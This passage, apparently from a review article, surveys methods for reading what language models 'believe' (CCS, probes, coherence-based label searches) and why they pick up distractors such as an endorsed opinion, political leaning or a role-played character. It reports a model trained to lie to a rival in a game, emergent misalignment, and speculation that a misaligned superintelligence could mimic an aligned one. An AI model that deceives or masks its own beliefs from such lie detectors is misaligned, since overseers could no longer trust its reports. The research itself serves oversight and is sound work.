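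Part of the failure is probably due to difficulty. The wording of a statement shows which side it favours, but judging whether it is correct may take a specific figure or voting record that a model with 8 billion parameters never learned. Even a perfect method could well score low on correctness for this reason. But a method that only lacked the facts would be expected to agree with each set of labels about half the time. Agreeing more with the leaning labels means that the method picked up political leaning, which it was not meant to find.

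The wording may have encouraged this a little, because both prompts introduce the text as a "Political Statement" and the claim about correctness repeats the word "political". This would be easy to check with a prompt that leaves the word out, and the TruthfulQA results suggest that such changes can matter.

The exception fits the variance explanation. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, truth sometimes lay along the second or fourth principal component of the pair differences. If the first component on LIAR corresponds to political leaning and a later one to correctness, an ensemble can recover some of what a single principal-component probe misses.

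### Online comments

Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for several kinds of incivility. Canavan and colleagues paired each comment with a claim that it has a particular property, such as "This comment is toxic" or "This comment is sexually explicit". That claim is the only indication of which property a method should look for.

Most methods identified toxicity well when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every unsupervised or easy-data method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

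Difficulty is a less convincing explanation here than on LIAR, because a model can recognise sexual content from the text alone. Overlap between the labels is more of a concern, because if many explicit comments are also toxic, even a perfect detector of explicitness would match a good share of the toxicity labels. A result of "about as well" is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a result of "better".

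The exceptions would not help someone choose a method in advance. Canavan and colleagues note in a post about the work that ensembles of principal components avoided the distractor on LIAR but not on Civil Comments. Bootstrapped prompting did the reverse. Someone without labels for the task could not tell which of the two datasets theirs resembled.

### Why prompting and easy labels fail too

The explanation of the banana experiment relied on normalisation. Zero-shot prompting neither normalises nor searches for a direction, yet its answers also followed political leaning when the question was about correctness. The easy-data probe gets its direction from labels rather than variance. So that explanation covers why CCS and the principal-component probe follow the most salient feature, but as it stands it cannot explain all of these results.

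Canavan and colleagues use "salient" more loosely, for features a model picks up more readily than truth. Their results could have a single cause of this kind or several different ones. With zero-shot prompting, the model predicts how a text will continue. A writer who has just quoted a professor will probably agree with the professor, and a writer judging political statements may call the ones from their own side correct. Label-free probes were meant to avoid this old problem by ignoring the model's output.

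A probe trained on easy labels can fail because the easy questions don't distinguish truth from other features that usually accompany it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in the wrong format, "(13)", and an incorrect one in the right format, "[11]".

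A probe trained on true and false statements about cities and translations ranked the correct answers above the incorrect ones only 10% of the time. It had apparently learned whether a reply follows instructions, which coincides with truth in most of what a chat model writes. Von Klinski and colleagues then added a third topic and questions with instructions to answer incorrectly to the training data, and the resulting probe ranked the answers perfectly.

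That repair works because someone identified the distractor and wrote examples in which it conflicts with truth. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more distractors remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe from earlier work scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for known distractors, but it scored 0.171, below the chance level of 0.5, on replies given in the role of characters with false beliefs.

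### Attempts to combine and repair the methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining easy labels with unsupervised training would offset the weaknesses of each. The unsupervised part would find features that matter in the hard questions, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth. An ensemble might also help because, even if the most salient feature isn't truth, truth may be among the next hundred.

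Both ideas sometimes improved the results, but neither did reliably. The easy labels can only rule out a distractor that appears in the easy data. Number comparisons involve no professors or political parties, so a direction that mixes truth with deference to professors would do as well on them as one that contains only truth.

The researchers also tried rescaling the probes in each ensemble so that their scores had the same variance. Without this step, a few high-variance probes can dominate the sum. Rescaling lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor, though it should have helped if the high-variance probes mainly carried the distractor. This suggests that the high-variance directions still held useful information about which solution was correct. It doesn't refute the salience explanation, since equal scaling also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

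An appendix tests cluster normalisation, the method of Laurito and colleagues that subtracts averages within groups of similar questions. On the problems with the professor, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component probe. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for almost every problem, so the questions didn't form suitable groups. The groups would need to reflect which solution the number matches, and this relation may not produce two separate clusters in the activations. The result is partly consistent with earlier ones, in which the method helped less against Alice's opinion than against random words.

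### Questions without a right answer

In another test, the distractor was the source of the question. Canavan and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, and mixed maths solutions with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. An ideal method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the value judgments in between.

They measured this with the share of the total variance that comes from within the maths scores:

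relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Here G is the set of scores on maths, and X is an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. If the maths scores are +1 and −1 in equal numbers and every political score is 0, the measure is 1. If the political scores are also split between +1 and −1, the measure is 0.5. If every maths solution gets +1 and every political statement gets −1, the measure is 0, because the method has only separated the two sources.

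No unsupervised or easy-data method reached 0.6, though some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. CCS largely separated maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues report in their post that it ended up "classifying all politically liberal answers as correct". Each round of bootstrapping uses the previous round's answers as examples, which may have turned a slight initial tendency into a rule.

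The mixture is artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that it makes the source of a question unusually easy to detect. But the political bias in the answers doesn't depend on that. The bias resembles the result on LIAR, here with a larger model and different data.

### Labels that predict one another

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting on these datasets instead of the better-known internal coherence maximisation, a label search that Wen and colleagues published in 2025.

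A set of labels D gets the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability of the labels, is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label when that label is hidden and the model sees all the other questions with their labels. I(D) is the number of contradictory pairs of labels, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

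Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. One pair consists of the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and the reverse claim. The other pair makes the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logically, exactly one statement in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code should score highest, because a model given one of these labels can use its concept of harmlessness to predict the other.

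Trying every labelling of a large dataset is impossible, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few questions at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

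Unlike CCS, this method does not need correct labels to determine which side means "true", because the words "True" and "False" already have a meaning for the model. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The table shows the test accuracy of Llama models trained on the resulting labels. For CCS, it gives the accuracy for the best layer and the better of the two signs.

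| Dataset | CCS (%) | Internal coherence maximisation (%) | Reference labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca, a test of helpfulness | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

Farquhar and colleagues argue that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this argument and write that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability does add a requirement that an arbitrary labelling would fail. For example, if someone labels questions by the day they were typed, a model can't predict one label from the rest.

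But a salient distractor passes this test easily. Suppose the labels on the maths problems follow the professor's opinion. They contain no contradictions, because the professor endorses one solution and not the other. After seeing a few examples, the model might predict each hidden label with 99% confidence. For 256 problems, P(D) would be about −2.6. If the model gave the correct labels a probability of 80% each, because the sums are hard, P(D) would be about −57. With these invented but plausible figures, the professor's labels score higher than the correct ones.

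### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that their method was bound to fail. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and they labelled that one as better. The prompt asked Llama 70B which poem was better without mentioning this preference. The method did no better than random guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model.

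The poem test fails for a different reason from the tests on LIAR and with the professor. Its target isn't salient, and nothing in the prompt identifies it. A human judge with the same instructions would do no better, so the result shows how much the user has to specify but little about the search itself. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, the prompt states the target plainly and the model has at least some of the knowledge it needs, but the method recovers something else. A clearer prompt would solve the problem with the poems but not the one on LIAR, where the prompt was already clear.

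### Why bootstrapping stood in for coherence

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues explain the substitution in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. This overlapping team tried to reproduce the results with the official code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the correct labels. Other researchers told the team that they had similar trouble.

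Computing time was another reason. Every step requires the model to predict each existing label again, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. On the datasets from the original study, simple methods such as bootstrapping performed almost as well as training on a small set of correct labels.

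Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA test may leak the correct labels, which the method was not supposed to use. The test's consistency rule forces two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels match. If one answer is obviously false, the rule can then reveal the labels of the others, so some of the 90.9% may come from this leak. The researchers caution that none of these datasets contained a feature more salient than truth.

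Internal coherence maximisation may fail on LIAR as bootstrapping did, but that is still a guess. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives some reason to expect the two methods to behave similarly, since it relates both to the aim of making a model's answers jointly as likely as possible. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, a probe based on mutual predictability also performed about as well as CCS. They think both reward a wide gap between the two classes, as the confidence part of the CCS loss does.

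One informal observation comes from a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, where a user described running the method on everyday moral dilemmas, which have no obvious right answer. When asked to explain its labels, the model described a split between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, dutiful risk-taking on the other. The user compared this to principal-component analysis, because the method seemed to have found a major source of variance. A model's explanation of its own labels is weak evidence, and nobody appears to have checked the split independently.

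### Coherent opinions of a named group

A set of labels can be coherent because it reflects a group's opinions, not only because it is true. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used the method to recover such opinions. They named a country or an American political affiliation in the prompt and had Llama-3.1-70B label survey questions as members of that group would answer them. A chat model then used the labels as examples to predict the group's answers to other questions.

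With these labels, the chat model predicted the most common answer in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey. For political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse on both surveys. The group's opinions were the target here, so the method worked as intended. But because it can produce a coherent set of one group's opinions that is about as useful as the real survey answers, a high coherence score can't show that the labels are true.

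The method did worst for groups that the model probably knew less about. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues supplied four real survey answers, one in each of four runs, for the questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy rose by more than thirty points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Such a large change from one answer per run suggests that several labellings had similar scores and that one well-chosen answer was enough to favour a more accurate one. Burns had hoped that a small hint of this kind would be enough for CCS, but this hint had to come from someone who already knew the answer.

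## Whether a character's beliefs can be told apart from the model's own

CCS might still be useful even if it can recover a character's opinion, as it seemed to with Alice's. It would be enough for the method to produce a few candidates that include the model's own view. Collin Burns made this argument in December 2022, the same month that Burns and colleagues released CCS.

### A short list of candidates

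Burns did not expect CCS in its published form to reveal what a superhuman model believes. Such a model would still have learned from human text, so it would probably represent what a human would say as well as what is true, and both features satisfy the consistency condition. His way around this rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find them all, for example by finding one with CCS and then searching for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first.
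3. One of these features is whether the text is actually true.
4. Researchers can work out which one it is without labels.

Burns argued that a model may often benefit from computing whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so, but would rarely benefit from computing whether Bill Gates would think so unless the prompt asks. He imagined that one to three more bits of information would then be needed to pick the right candidate from two to eight. He thought that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

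Burns also sketched two ways to choose among the candidates. Researchers could separate the model's view from a human's by asking questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should then give about 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. They could separate the truth from what a deceptive AI would say by looking at the questions on which the two candidates disagree, since those are the deceptive AI's lies. Burns guessed that a model must keep track of the lies to simulate them, so the liar's representations should predict them better than the truthful candidate's do.

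A reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, and Burns answered that researchers could pick questions on which people have no real opinion. That helps, but the approach also requires a probe output near 0.5 to mean that a human would be unsure, and the CCS loss pushes outputs away from 0.5 anyway.

A search for uncorrelated features works poorly when the candidates mostly agree. If two features each split the questions evenly and agree on a share a of them, their correlation is 2a − 1. Truth and human opinion might agree on 95% of ordinary questions, for a correlation of 0.9, so a search that found one would miss the other. Requiring only that the directions be at right angles would not solve this, since Roger's twenty probes were at right angles and almost equally accurate. Telling truth from opinion this way requires many questions where people are wrong or have no view,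 and nobody can easily check the result on those questions.

The Alice experiments are weak evidence against the short list, because Burns had made an exception for views that the prompt brings up, and the Alice prompt states Alice's opinion in every text. The probes may also have only detected whether her word matched the answer word. The exception still matters in practice, because ordinary documents and conversations are full of other people's opinions.

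### Hundreds of viewpoints

Burns had imagined a model with features for the beliefs of a human, an aligned AI and a misaligned AI. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Robert Huben expected there could be hundreds of such features, because GPT models are good at role-play and can capture much of the variety in human opinion. His examples included a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman "banal-liberal". These characters would disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge could have a "stronger signal" than the rest, but he wanted to see experimental evidence.

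Huben also pointed out that the 2022 tests compared the probes' outputs with the correct answers, which measures a model's knowledge only if the model knows those answers. A method that classifies the sentiment of reviews well might do worse on questions about the model's own plans, for which nobody has labels.

Huben also objected that the answer word could survive normalisation. Suppose a feature is +1 for texts ending in "Yes" and −1 for texts ending in "No", but with the signs reversed in a random tenth of the pairs. The feature then averages 0.8 over the "Yes" texts and −0.8 over the "No" texts. Subtracting these averages leaves +0.2 and −0.2 in most pairs, and −1.8 and +1.8 in the others. The two texts in each pair still have opposite signs, so a probe with large enough weights can reach a low loss while answering "Yes" to nine questions in ten. When Huben asked Burns about this by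 email, Burns replied that empirically it "just seems like the method works", and Huben was satisfied. The DeepMind team reported its results with "Banana" and "Shed" about a year later.

A reader of Burns's argument thought the number of candidate views could grow exponentially. Suppose a model sorts disputed claims into groups, such as those that divide Democrats from Republicans, and has a separate direction for each group. A probe can add or subtract each direction. Every combination labels one statement in each contrast pair true and the other false, so each is a perfectly consistent view. Ten groups give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 views, and thirty give more than a billion.

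Another reader replied that a model can't have exponentially many features because it has a limited number of parameters. That reply partly addresses a different claim, since the model in this example stores only thirty directions. A probe can combine them, and the CCS loss depends only on the combination. If the groups are equally salient, every combination also has the same variance, so neither the loss nor salience distinguishes the correct one. The argument fails if the model also has a single direction for truth across all the groups, as Burns expected.

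### Simulated experts and near copies

Farquhar and colleagues generalized the objection. They expect the models behind future agents to simulate many other agents and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A network can represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, provided that few are active at once, so there may be too many candidate features to check. Some features may also appear only under particular prompts, so a researcher could check every candidate under one prompt and still miss the model's own knowledge.

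The simulated agents need not be human, which undermines Burns's test with questions that humans can't answer. A misaligned superintelligence would probably have a good model of an aligned one, and both would answer such questions confidently. Farquhar and colleagues also consider a copy of the agent that is wrong about the claim under examination but agrees with the agent on everything else. An agent might well imagine such a copy, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong.

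This example is speculative and sets a very high standard. Someone checking whether a model is repeating a popular misconception doesn't need to rule out an imaginary copy that differs on one point. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the problem also affects people who only want accurate predictions, because the simulated agents may disagree about important predictions and the available labels may not show which agent is right.

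In a poll, five of the six researchers who wrote the DeepMind paper were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They still thought partial solutions to the general problem of eliciting knowledge were "hard but possible".

They named three findings that would substantially change their minds about this family of methods:

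- a demonstration, from the workings of a model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates
- an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the agent's own knowledge is among the features a method has recovered

Farquhar and his co-authors thought the 2022 paper by Burns and his co-authors gave no evidence that the features CCS found included the model's own knowledge, because a simulated person's knowledge could agree with the human labels just as often. This point was close to the centre of their disagreement with the paper. They thought it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge in a distinctive way, but they tried and failed to think of a loss that would exploit this.

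Burns commented on drafts of the DeepMind work, but neither he nor his co-authors seem to have published a direct reply. The closest work to a reply is the label search that Burns published with Wen and colleagues, which is an attempt to meet the second condition. However, a coherent set of someone else's opinions can also score well in that search.

### A model with no view of its own

Both sides of this debate assume that the model has its own beliefs. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues denies this for models like Chinchilla, which have only had pretraining. On this view, pretraining produces a simulator of the people who write text, so a probe can find only the beliefs of simulated people. Something like the model's own knowledge might arise later, when further training makes the model play one consistent character, such as a helpful assistant.

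The closest thing to a purely pretrained model's own beliefs would be a kind of average human opinion, weighted by the evidence and not yet adjusted for the speaker. The commenter would look for it about halfway through the network, expecting early layers to work out the average and later ones to apply the biases of whoever seems to be writing.

Someone who replied agreed that pretrained models probably contain mostly human-level simulations but was not reassured. Researchers mainly want to examine agents built on language models, and concepts learned from human text might combine to simulate agents that never appeared in that text.

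Burns's own view in 2022 was fairly close to the commenter's. He guessed that the models of the time represented only roughly "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for what the model itself thinks would appear only in superhuman models. He thought there was about a 75–80% chance that superhuman models would represent truth in a usable way, if necessary after small changes to the prompt or the training.

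If this guess is right, the experiments on Chinchilla and T5 showed CCS recovering one person's opinion instead of what a typical reader would say. They could not have shown it recovering a character's belief instead of the model's own. This makes them a less direct test of Burns's plan, but it doesn't help the plan much, because a method that recovers Alice's opinion instead of a typical reader's may also recover it instead of the model's own belief.

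### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and Belrose made the quirky models that EleutherAI used to test VINC-S. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

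In the main test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions in prompts with Alice, then applied to the hardest quarter in prompts with Bob.

They report how much of the gap between two reference probes each method recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each score is again the chance of ranking a true answer above a false one. The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from one trained with correct labels in prompts with Alice. Recovering 0.75 of the gap therefore means a score of 0.53 + 0.75 · 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

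| Probe | Gap recovered after training on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered after training on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (labels) | 0.75 | – |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs (labels) | 0.72 | – |
| Logistic regression at the end of the prompt (labels) | 0.68 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Principal-component probe | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The labelled probes recovered most of the gap, even though the model was giving wrong answers and the questions were harder than any in the training data. The best method recovered 0.89 of the gap when the training questions were not limited to easy ones. The label-free probes recovered about half of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, which shows that they can find something close to the truth in a model answering as Bob.

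The last column shows results for the label-free methods as people would use them, on all the available questions and without needing to know which ones are trustworthy. CCS recovered almost nothing in this setting, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose its sign. Mallen and Belrose conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

They don't report what the probes found instead, but the algebra of the banana test suggests some candidates. One is the product of the name and the answer word, which gives a low loss because "Alice" and "Bob" divide the questions into two groups, just as "Banana" and "Shed" did. Another is the answer the named character would give, which also gives a low loss. Neither is an alternative to the truth when every training prompt contains "Alice", because the name never varies and Alice's answers are correct.

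### Middle layers and late layers

The labelled probes' results depended a good deal on the layer. In the middle of the network, a logistic regression trained on prompts with Alice usually still predicted the correct answer in prompts with Bob. In later layers, it sometimes predicted the answer the model was about to give instead. This fits the commenter's picture of a network that first computes a general view and then adapts it to the speaker.

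The late layers still encoded the truth. A probe trained on correct labels in prompts with Bob scored 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for prompts with Alice. So a late-layer probe trained only on prompts with Alice fails because it has learned a direction that tracks the model's answer rather than the truth.

Mallen and Belrose choose the earliest layer where a probe's margin over guessing is at least 95% of its best at any layer, measured on the same kind of questions it was trained on. The rule needs labels only for easy questions, so someone with a few trusted examples could also use it for a probe trained without labels.

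The label-free probes, CCS and the principal-component probe, had one advantage in that they rarely switched to Bob's answers, even in late layers. Their performance on Alice's easy questions also predicted their performance with Bob, whereas labelled probes that did equally well in training could behave quite differently afterwards. Mallen and Belrose suggest building the label-free probes' tendency into a labelled method, because the label-free probes were not very accurate to begin with.

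It is less clear that the truth has a special status in these models. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers also failed to follow the model's output when the researchers moved them to prompts with Alice, leaning towards Bob's answers even though the model was now giving correct ones. So both Bob's rule and the truth stay readable whichever name is in the prompt, perhaps because many of Bob's rules are simple properties of the text, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The result is therefore weaker evidence for the first of the DeepMind team's conditions than it first appears.

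Prompt wording also had a large effect. On Mistral-7B, replacing a single template with a mixture of at least ten reduced the gap recovered by CCS from 0.67 to −0.01, and by the principal-component probe from 0.59 to 0.06. For logistic regression on contrast pairs, it fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. When all the templates ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 0.52 and the principal-component probe 0.64. Asking for an evaluation seems to have made the truth prominent again, as the longer prompts did for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA.

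The probes worked better as anomaly detectors. Mallen and Belrose combined a probe's outputs from every layer into one vector for each question and measured how unusual that vector was compared with those for Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.90 using CCS probes and 0.95 using the best labelled probes. The detector did much worse on three datasets where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that it doesn't just recognise the name. It can detect a change in how the model is answering, but it doesn't reveal the right answer.

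### Darwin and the aether

Bob is an artificial character whose mistakes come from brief fine-tuning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* instead tests characters that models already know from pretraining. In its experiments, Llama 3.3 70B plays ten historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Renaissance adviser.

One experiment compared two sets of statements for each character, all false by modern standards. People in the character's era believed one set, which included "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and would have rejected the other. A linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false statements then scored both sets. If role-play changed only what the model says, the probe should still score the two sets as equally false.

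With a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. The prompt lowered the raw probe scores for every category of statement, including true ones. Scores fell by 0.91 for falsehoods believed in the character's era and by 1.88 for other falsehoods. The character's false beliefs therefore became slightly more plausible relative to other falsehoods, but their scores did not reach the range of true statements.

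To compare kinds of training, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. These scores are on a different scale from the ones above. The researchers also checked whether the trained models would defend a false claim when challenged and use it in later reasoning.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defends the claim (%) | Reasons from the claim (%) |
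|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that starts from a written account of the character's worldview and ends with self-descriptions the model writes in character. Emergent misalignment is a broad shift towards harmful behavior after training on a narrow kind of bad data, here bad medical advice.

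The order in the table is plausible, but the figures are not strictly comparable. The misaligned model's score comes from different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. Elsewhere, the paper describes +0.124 as the movement relative to falsehoods that the era rejected, but it gives no such comparison for the +0.05. It is fairly safe to conclude that ordinary role-play moved the scores very little and that some kinds of training moved them more.

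The study also tested whether "believed in that era" and "true" are the same feature. A probe trained to separate falsehoods that people of the era believed from those they rejected was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction. Roger's twenty probes showed that the angle alone proves little, but the truth probe's scores are more convincing. They averaged −1.10 for the believed falsehoods and −0.97 for the rejected ones, compared with +0.41 for true statements that people of the era accepted.

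This is the best evidence so far that a model represents a character's beliefs separately from the truth, though it concerns the shared beliefs of an era more than those of one person. The researchers' caveat that their probes may track likelihood or coherence applies here too. The two averages are slight evidence against that explanation, because statements that many people once believed should appear more often in text than arbitrary falsehoods, yet they scored no higher.

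The probe scores were also weakly related to behavior. Models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so most of the variation in what a model defends comes from something else.

### Probes that follow the answer

Two other studies from 2026 show how a probe trained on correct labels can measure something other than truth. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct. He then kept the probe fixed while a user repeated the question, agreed, objected or gave a different answer.

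On Qwen2.5-7B, the score usually rose when the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, including for 79 of the 80 questions in one set. It also rose when the model changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when the model changed from right to wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

Only the repeated errors are evidence against the probe tracking truth, since a truth probe should react the same way to the other two changes. Persistence alone doesn't explain why the score rises when the answer changes. The score may partly reflect how easily the model produces its answer, because the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns. The result held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training data, and there was some support from Llama-3-8B after the researcher trimmed its answers,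 but the result did not hold on such questions for four other models.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game to isolate a simpler problem. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling the ally the correct bit and the rival the wrong one. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained this way lied to the rival on every test.

In conversations with the ally, the model is always supposed to give the true answer. At the last layer, a probe trained only on those conversations scored an average of 0.006 over three training runs when tested on conversations with the rival, which means it ranked the bits almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the paper does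 not attribute the whole improvement to mixing the two kinds of conversation.

Comparisons between models or prompts can also mislead when a new probe is trained for each one, because a difference in scores can come from the probe rather than the model. In the paper, the researcher trained a new probe for each of several system prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. Under one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 with the rival, while a probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly with the ally.

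The role-play study faces the same risk, because it retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model. A check of the misaligned models with the original model's probe found equal or larger shifts, which makes the result for those models more secure. The game is also a narrow test. Its prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input rather than something the model had to work out.

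### Where the labels did the work

The labelled studies make Burns's hope somewhat more credible. They show that a truth direction can remain readable while a model answers as Bob or speaks as Darwin, and that this direction can differ from the one for the character's view. The direction exists regardless of how someone finds it, so a label-free method could in principle find it too. CCS partly did when Mallen and Belrose trained it on Alice's easy questions.

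The way these studies pick the right direction doesn't carry over. In the notation of the banana test, L stands for the answer word, A for the correct answer, and L·A for truth. Let R be +1 when an ally asks and −1 when a rival does. The answer the model is supposed to give is then L·A·R. A probe can reach a low loss with either L·A or L·A·R.

Adding conversations with the rival solves the problem when the probe is trained with labels, because the labels match L·A and not L·A·R. Without labels, it can make the problem worse. When only allies ask, the two products are identical, so a probe can't go wrong on the questions it has seen. Adding rivals makes the products differ, and nothing in the loss favours the one that matches the truth. As expected from this, the gap recovered by CCS fell from 0.54 to 0.15 once the training data included Bob.

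Training a label-free probe only on texts where no character's view differs from the truth would remove the competing opinion, but choosing those texts requires roughly the knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Because the character's view and the truth match in those texts, the probe could also learn to track either one, and could then give the character's answer on texts where they differ.

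In all of these studies, a statement is labeled "true" if a well-informed person today would accept it. A probe for the model's own belief and a probe for such a person's opinion would therefore give nearly the same results on Bob's sums and Darwin's aether. The studies can distinguish the truth from a mistaken character's beliefs but not from a knowledgeable one's, so they don't meet the third of the DeepMind team's conditions. Burns's questions that no human can answer would be a better test. One of his readers suggested open scientific questions that researchers expect to settle soon as a practical source of test questions, since the labels would become available after the probe was run.
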